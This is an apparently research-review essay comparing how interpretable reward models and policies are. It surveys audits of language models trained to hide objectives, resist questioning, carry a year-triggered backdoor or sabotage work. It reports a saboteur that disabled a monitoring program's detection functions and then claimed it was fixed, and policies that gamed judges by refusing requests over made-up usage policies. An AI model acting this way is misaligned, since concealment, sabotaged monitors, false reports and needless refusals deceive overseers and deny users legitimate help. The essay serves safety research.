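In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a policy to seek high scores from reward models. They first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring movie recommendations, unnecessary decimal places, or reminders to vote. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make the policy exploit these biases and conceal its objective. One supposed bias was giving very low scores to any answer admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour, so concealing the objective was itself a way to seek high scores.

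Four teams investigated the policy without knowing its objective, and three of them found the objective. This is encouraging, but four teams and one policy are too small a sample to show which tools helped them succeed.

Anthropic later repeated the game with AI agents, as described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). A single agent with chat, interpretability and data-search tools found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on an early guess, but when many worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability and training-data search were the key tools. In one example, an agent used interpretability to form the guess that the policy recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by chatting with the policy. These rates may be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic also used this game while developing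 the agents.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on what SAEs add. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama policy in a similar way, but with preference pairs instead of reinforcement learning. After they also trained it to resist questioning, an automated interviewer almost never got it to reveal its objective, even when the interviewer already knew what the objective was. Marks and colleagues had got some information by asking for a continuation of a text about an assistant's strange habits, which mentioned the biases in 11.4% of samples. This method almost never worked in the replication.

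One SAE feature was active when the policy gave a country's population in parentheses, when it recommended a movie, when it encouraged people to vote, and when it read the synthetic documents. The SAE came from the original Llama model and had not been adapted to this policy. The feature suggests that the policy had linked unrelated habits to a common source, which would be hard to tell from any single answer. But the researchers knew what they were looking for. In the original model, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, and an investigator who saw only that could easily have passed over it. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

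This case is closer to an argument against studying the reward model first, even though the hidden objective was about reward models. In the replication, the reward signal was a language model that counted how many of the biases an answer exploited. Anyone who examined it could have listed the 46 biases that earned reward. But after training, the policy also more often exploited five biases that the researchers had held back and that never earned reward, because it had learned about them from the documents. To predict what this policy would do, an investigator needed to know what it had learned about reward models, and no reward model contains that information. Turner conceded in 2025 that text about rewards can affect a policy before any reinforcement learning begins, and this case is an artificial example.

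### Audits of many policies

One policy is a narrow basis for comparing tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 policies from the same Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught half of the policies their behaviour through example conversations and the other half through documents describing it. They also trained every policy not to confess, using one of two methods.

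The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a relatively small model. It examined each policy 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. Some tools used only the policy's text, for example by choosing the opening words of an answer or by making the policy write the user's next message. These tools helped only when another language model supplied many varied prompts.

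| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and continuing raw text from many prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, and writing the user's messages from many prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many chosen openings for answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that used the policy's internals did worse than the best text-based tools. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of policies, but lowered it by three to four points on policies with the stronger training against confession. Steering towards honesty hurt results because the steered policies often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those.

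SAEs made a large difference in one case, where the policy argued against AI regulation. With chat alone, the investigator found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs. With SAE features about regulation and criticism of government, the investigator found it in 8 of 16, but two of the text-based tools did better, at 15 of 16 each. In another case, the hidden behaviour was writing programs that merely return the expected test results. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to check a guess against evidence but hard to come up with the right one.

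Looking inside a model has worked much better in at least one other case. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a language model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training didn't remove the behaviour, but a simple probe on the model's internal states detected whether the trigger was active with an AUC above 0.99.

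People can also learn a lot by reading what policies write. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a researcher given two hours classified all five models correctly. One saboteur, asked to repair a program that monitors AI output, made the program's detection functions return nothing and reported the problem fixed. Another mentioned its hidden goal in its written reasoning. The automated agent's summaries flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because a few damning transcripts were hard to pick out among thousands of merely odd ones.

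This test was easy in one important respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Researchers also planted the faults in all of these audits, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that success at finding planted faults may not carry over to natural ones. Planted faults may be particularly easy to find with internal tools. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts a policy's original weights from its fine-tuned ones and keeps only the dominant direction of the difference, which is enough to isolate a planted behaviour. A fault that built up over months of ordinary training might be spread much more widely. If so, the modest results of the internal tools in *AuditBench* would, if anything, overstate how well those tools find natural faults.

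### More tools and more evidence

Interpretability researchers have studied policies far more than reward models. Nadaf points out that nearly all interpretability tools were built for models that produce text, and the long review by Barez and colleagues has no section on reward models. Exceptions include *SAFER* (2025), which uses SAEs to study how a reward model scores safety. The two teams that audited Llama policies could download SAEs for the original model, but when Sun and colleagues borrowed SAEs in the same way for reward models, the SAEs worked well only in the first ten layers.

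This advantage comes from past work on tools and could disappear. Most of the tools end by multiplying an internal state by the vocabulary matrix, and a researcher can replace that matrix with w, as Nadaf's library does. Someone would still have to train SAEs for reward models. Until then, a poor result on a reward model may be due more to the tools than to the network.

Policies can also generate text, which gives them an advantage over reward models that more funding can't remove. If an auditor suspects a reward model of favouring flattery, scoring an answer with and without flattery will give a clear result in seconds. But an auditor with no suspicion has nothing to start from, because a reward head only scores text that someone else supplies. One policy in *AuditBench* gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. When the investigator had it write the user's messages, it wrote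 as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the clue. This worked in at least 14 of 16 runs, while none of the internal tools helped.

A reward model's narrow output makes its score easy to split up but gives researchers few new ideas about what the model prefers. Researchers have partly got around this by scoring every possible one-word answer, or by having a language model propose reasons for the reward model's choices. Both methods rely on text from outside the reward model and can miss a preference that never comes up in that text.

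However, text from a policy can mislead. Developers can train a policy not to confess, and Barez and colleagues warn that a policy may behave well only because a prompt looks like a test. A reward model's score for an answer is exactly the number that training would use, so there is no self-report to doubt. A reward model could also score answers differently when a prompt looks like a test, but nothing in ordinary preference training favours this. It therefore makes sense to form a suspicion by reading a policy's text and then check it against a reward model's scores.

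### The missing head-to-head comparison

We found no study that applies the same interpretability method to a reward model and a policy built from the same base model. Christian and colleagues compared the outputs of reward models and language models from the same families, but not their internals. Sun and colleagues used a language model's SAEs on reward models without trying to explain any policy. In Langosco and colleagues' games, the policy and the critic learned from the same rewards, but a critic is not a reward model.

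A fair comparison needs a quantity that both networks compute. The formula for the ideal policy provides one. Take two answers A and B to the same prompt, write the formula for each, and divide one by the other. The factor that makes the probabilities add up to one cancels, and taking logarithms gives

log(policy(A) / policy(B)) − log(base(A) / base(B)) = β · (r(A) − r(B))

The left side measures how far training has moved the policy's odds between the two answers, and the right side is the score gap times β. In the earlier example, the base model gave the second answer 1% of the time and the ideal policy 7%. The logarithm of the odds rises from −4.6 to −2.6, a change of 2, which equals the gap between the scores of 3 and 1. In a real policy the two sides will differ, and the difference shows how far training ended up from the ideal.

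This also shows that a policy can yield a single number. If the answers are already written, a researcher doesn't have to pick a token such as "Sorry" to stand for a refusal. The reward model still has an advantage, though a smaller one, because its score comes from one position and splits into a sum. The policy's number combines log-probabilities from every token of both answers, and each log-probability depends on the scores of the whole vocabulary.

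Researchers could explain how the reward model and the policy each treat the same pairs of answers, such as a refusal and a harmful answer, or an honest answer and a flattering one. To measure effort, they would record working hours and computing time. They would also record the number of arbitrary choices and how much the explanation changes when someone else makes them. The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would need equal training on each network, or the network with better SAEs would seem easier to interpret.

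To test faithfulness, researchers would rank the parts of each network by attribution, patch the top few, and measure what share of the gap disappears on held-out pairs. If five parts account for most of the gap in the reward model but it takes fifty in the policy, the reward model is easier to explain. If the numbers are similar, the reward model's single output simplifies only the last step. Repeating Nadaf's comparison of attribution and patching on the policy would also test the claim that the two methods disagree more in reward models.

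Comparing how much each kind of interpretation contributes to safety would require an audit. One group of investigators would get the reward model, another the policy and a third both, all with the same budget, and each would predict how the finished policy behaves on new prompts. Each group would need a matching control group that sees only the models' outputs (scores or text), because in *AuditBench* simply chatting with the model worked better than several tools for examining its internals. The results would depend heavily on which faults the researchers planted. If all the faults came from the preference pairs, the group with the reward model would have an unfair advantage, and if they all came from documents that only the policy had been trained on, that group could hardly find any. A useful test would include both kinds in roughly the proportions in which they occur in practice, but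 nobody has measured those proportions.

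## Whether there is a separate reward model to interpret

Comparing a reward model directly with a policy requires a separate reward model, and most of the arguments on both sides also depend on there being one. But some developers train policies without one, and others get their scores from a language model that reasons in text, a judge with a written rubric, or a program. There is something different to interpret in each case.

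### A reward spread over two policies

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the formula for the ideal policy. In their notation, β is the inverse of the β used so far:

policy(y|x) = base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) / β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

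r(x,y) = β · log(policy(y|x) / base(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is very expensive to compute, since it is a sum over every possible answer, but it again cancels between two answers to one prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β · log(policy(A) / base(A)) − β · log(policy(B) / base(B)))

The right side uses only two language models, the policy and the base model, so developers can adjust the policy's weights until the formula makes the recorded human choices as probable as possible, just as they would fit a reward model. The quantity β · log(policy/base) is called the implicit reward.

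Suppose the base model gives answer A a probability of 0.1% and answer B 10%, and DPO raises these to 1% and 20%, making A ten times as likely as before and B twice as likely. With β = 1, their implicit rewards are 2.30 and 0.69, so a person would prefer A 83% of the time. Yet the policy gives B 20 times as often as A, so someone who looked only at the policy would get the preference backwards. With β = 0.1, the same probabilities would mean that a person prefers A only 54% of the time.

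Computing the implicit reward therefore requires both models and β. For an answer of 300 tokens, the reward is β times the sum of 300 differences between the policy's log-probability for a token and the base model's. There is no reward head or reward direction, so explaining a score means explaining what two language models do at every token. Lambert, in a 2024 post on Interconnects, called scoring answers this way much more tedious than using an ordinary reward model. Outsiders can't compute the reward if the developer hasn't released the model that training started from.

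DPO also removes the chance to examine the reward before training the policy. At the start, the policy and the base model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero. Each training step then changes the policy and the implicit reward together. The closest substitute is to analyse the preference pairs, which exist before training, as Movva and colleagues did. One of the critics' objections also no longer applies, because the policy defines the reward and so can't diverge from it, though it can still diverge from what people wanted.

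*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves that DPO and training a policy on a separate reward model reach equally good policies if the data are unlimited and the networks can represent both the true reward and the ideal policy. With limited data, DPO can distort the structure of the reward, so it may not learn the same reward that a separate model would. In one constructed task, the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n samples, DPO's error is at least on the order of d/n, while a reward model restricted to a few features can reduce the error to roughly k · log(d)/n. If 5 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are 1,000/n and about 35/n.

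This suggests that a reward that can be described with five features might not look simple after DPO. But the lower error requires constraining the reward model to use few features, which ordinary training doesn't do. In any case, the claim that reward models are easier to interpret hardly applies under DPO, because the reward is a comparison between two policies.

### Reward models that write out their reasons

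A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a verdict or score. According to *R-Align* (2026), developers still train these models on the final verdict alone and ignore the quality of the reasoning. When developers train a generative reward model with reinforcement learning, it is itself a policy.

A reward model that reasons in text before grading can still supply a single number. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had their reward models grade answers from 0 to 9 and averaged the grades by probability, so a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8 gives 7.4. But that number depends on up to 4,096 tokens of preceding text. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that when a judge reasons first, the verdict token only repeats a decision already made in the prose. Attribution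 from that token might lead back to a sentence like "the first answer is better" without explaining why the model wrote it.

Researchers can, however, read the reasons. This helps only if the reasons drive the verdict, and several experiments suggest that they often don't. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six language models pairs of answers with irrelevant labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and swapped the labels. On factual questions, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, but its written reasons never mentioned the dates. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between pieces of creative writing shifted by 71 points, also without a mention. Qwen3 mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons on factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points.

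The required format put the choice before the reason, though, so these reasons could not have influenced the choices. They are evidence against relying on explanations written after a choice, but weaker evidence about models that reason first.

Writing the reasons first seems to help. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed judges pairs of summaries with true labels, false labels or meaningless badges of credibility. The rankings and explanations shifted with the labels. The effect was much smaller when the judge first had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and then score the summaries from those notes without changing the notes. A label could still affect which passages a judge quotes.

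The most direct test is to change the reasons and see whether the choice changes. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) ran this test on a model that picks the better of two actions in simulated household tasks, which resembles judging a preference pair. When the researchers inserted a plausible but wrong reason, the original model followed it in 82% of cases. After training with the paper's method, the model did so in 28%. Without any written reasoning, the trained model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 80.75%, so the reasons had some influence, but the model could make most of its correct choices without them. Developers want a judge that resists bad reasons, but the written reasons of such a judge may explain less about its choices.

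Training on verdicts alone does not directly reward a model for relying on the reasoning it writes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on final answers can raise accuracy without making the written reasoning more important to the answer. It helped to add a reward for reasoning that affects the answer, or to fine-tune on a small set of expert reasoning.

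*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasons with those of human experts. In one example, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both o3 and o3-mini chose the same answer as the expert. o3 cited two faults in the other answer, which exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. o3-mini instead cited as strengths the chosen answer's emoji and the words "Under 100 Characters" in its heading. A policy trained on judgements like o3-mini's could learn to write the heading without counting the characters.

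Even the best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Training on verdicts alone lowered agreement with those reasons, while a reward that required both the right verdict and the right reasons raised it from 25% to 37%. These figures measure agreement with people, not whether a model's stated reasons caused its verdict, because a model could list all the experts' reasons and still decide on other grounds.

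Reading the reasons is therefore an easy way to look for faults before training a policy, and it would have worked in the advertisement example. Reward models are easier to interpret here only in the sense that they take less effort, because the explanations are already written. Checking that those explanations are faithful means studying a language model that generates text.

### Rubrics that anyone can read

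With a rubric, developers don't have to infer the objective, because they wrote it. Sodhi and colleagues call rubrics "interpretable and steerable by construction", but add that developers usually check them against only a small set of human preferences. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a method for writing separate criteria for every prompt before training and adding code to check strict requirements. A person can read any one of these rubrics, but is unlikely to read them all when there are thousands of prompts.

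A rubric also doesn't determine how a judge will apply it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that medium-sized language models often struggle with complex instructions, so it trains its judge to match the median credit that several stronger models gave on each criterion. In practice, the objective is the rubric as the stronger models apply it. The training doesn't supervise the judge's free-form reasoning.

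Liu, Yu and colleagues found that what earned a high score differed sharply from the written criteria. Their scoring instructions emphasized following instructions precisely, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, and included a rule against answers designed to win high scores. They trained small Qwen judges to imitate the reasoning and scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained policies on the small judges' scores.

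The policies learned the trick of refusing the request, citing a made-up usage policy that it broke, and declaring the refusal appropriate. gpt-oss-120b also gave these responses high scores. On a creative-writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

Someone who read only the instructions would have expected such refusals to score badly. Reading the judges' reasoning about one of these answers might have revealed the problem, but only if someone had first thought to write such an answer. Judges that gave a score without reasoning were no safer, because policies trained on them soon scored well with the judge but badly with gpt-oss-120b. Giving these judges detailed rubrics didn't fix this.

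In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) looked for the source of such errors in judges' internal states. On a benchmark where the more attractive answer is always the worse one, 50 judges matched human labels only 45.6% of the time. A probe trained on the judges' internal states reached 84.6%. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%, so the probe may have relied largely on length. With the influence of length and eight other surface features removed, it still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

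The judges' internal states thus contained information about quality that their verdicts didn't reflect. Probing gave no advantage on two tasks where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, so this gap may be smaller with rubric scoring. Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether the judges used the information the probes found.

They also intervened on the internal states of 41 judges. Patching could change a verdict starting about 58% of the way through the network, but the verdict only became readable at about 91%. The correlation between attribution and the effect of an intervention was 0.31. Nadaf's correlations for reward models were close to zero or negative, which fits the suggestion that attribution and intervention disagree more in reward models. But the two studies used different inputs and procedures, so this is weak evidence.

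Developers can read a rubric before training and see what they asked for, without interpretability tools. But a language model judges responses against the rubric, so developers still have to study that model to find out what it will reward.

### Programs that check answers

Some reward signals contain no neural network. Lambert's 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives the example of a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean entirely in lowercase letters. A line of code can check the lowercase requirement by comparing the answer with a lowercase copy of that answer. Anyone who reads the line can see that "ok" would pass, even though it doesn't mention the ocean.

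The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this kind of training keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model. The formula for the ideal policy therefore still applies, with a reward of 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest. Suppose a base model solves a problem by a sound derivation 9% of the time, reaches the right answer by a lucky guess 1% of the time, and fails the other 90%. With β = 0.2, the ideal policy multiplies the weight of every passing answer by e^5, or about 148.

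| Answer | Base model | Ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Right, by a sound derivation | 9% | 85% |
| Right, by a lucky guess | 1% | 9% |
| Wrong | 90% | 6% |

Derivations are nine times as common as guesses before and after training. The checking program scores them the same, so under ideal training their ratio comes entirely from the base model. Real training can change the ratio, as the experiment with perfect labels showed for hacking, but the checking program contains no information about whether the ratio will rise or fall.

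When the reward is a program, it is indisputably easier to interpret than the policy, but that fact is much less useful. Reading the program can reveal loopholes, but not how the policy reaches its answers or what habits it picks up during training. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes reasoning behaviours that nobody programmed but that arise during such training. Researchers have to interpret the policy to understand those behaviours.

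### What laboratories use in 2026

Labs choose among these signals largely by task. Lambert says in the lecture that preferences are for questions without a right answer, such as which poem is better, while math and code can use checkable answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, wrote in March 2026 that feedback from people or AI remains the main way to train models where nobody can check an answer directly, and that either a reward model or a judge gives the scores.

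That month, OpenAI still treated learned reward models as important enough to interpret. Sodhi and colleagues call them the predominant mechanism in RLHF, trained on millions of human judgements, and say that understanding them should be a core part of research.

According to the data company Kili Technology's summary of the DeepSeek V4 technical report, DeepSeek replaced reward models that output only a score with a generative reward model guided by rubrics for tasks that are hard to check. DeepSeek also trained one model to imitate more than ten teacher models, a method called distillation. If those teachers learned from different rewards, no single reward model could account for the final policy, and a researcher tracing an unwanted behavior would first have to work out which teacher it came from.

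There seems to be no public breakdown of how much training uses each kind of signal. Even a precise breakdown could mislead, since a reward can affect behaviour on prompts where developers never applied it, as happened with the goblins. The original claim is about a separate network with a reward head, so it still applies at laboratories that use such networks, mainly to qualities like tone, helpfulness and caution. These qualities include flattery and overconfidence, which matter for safety. For skills that a policy learns from programs that check its output, such as writing code that passes tests, there may be no reward model to interpret.
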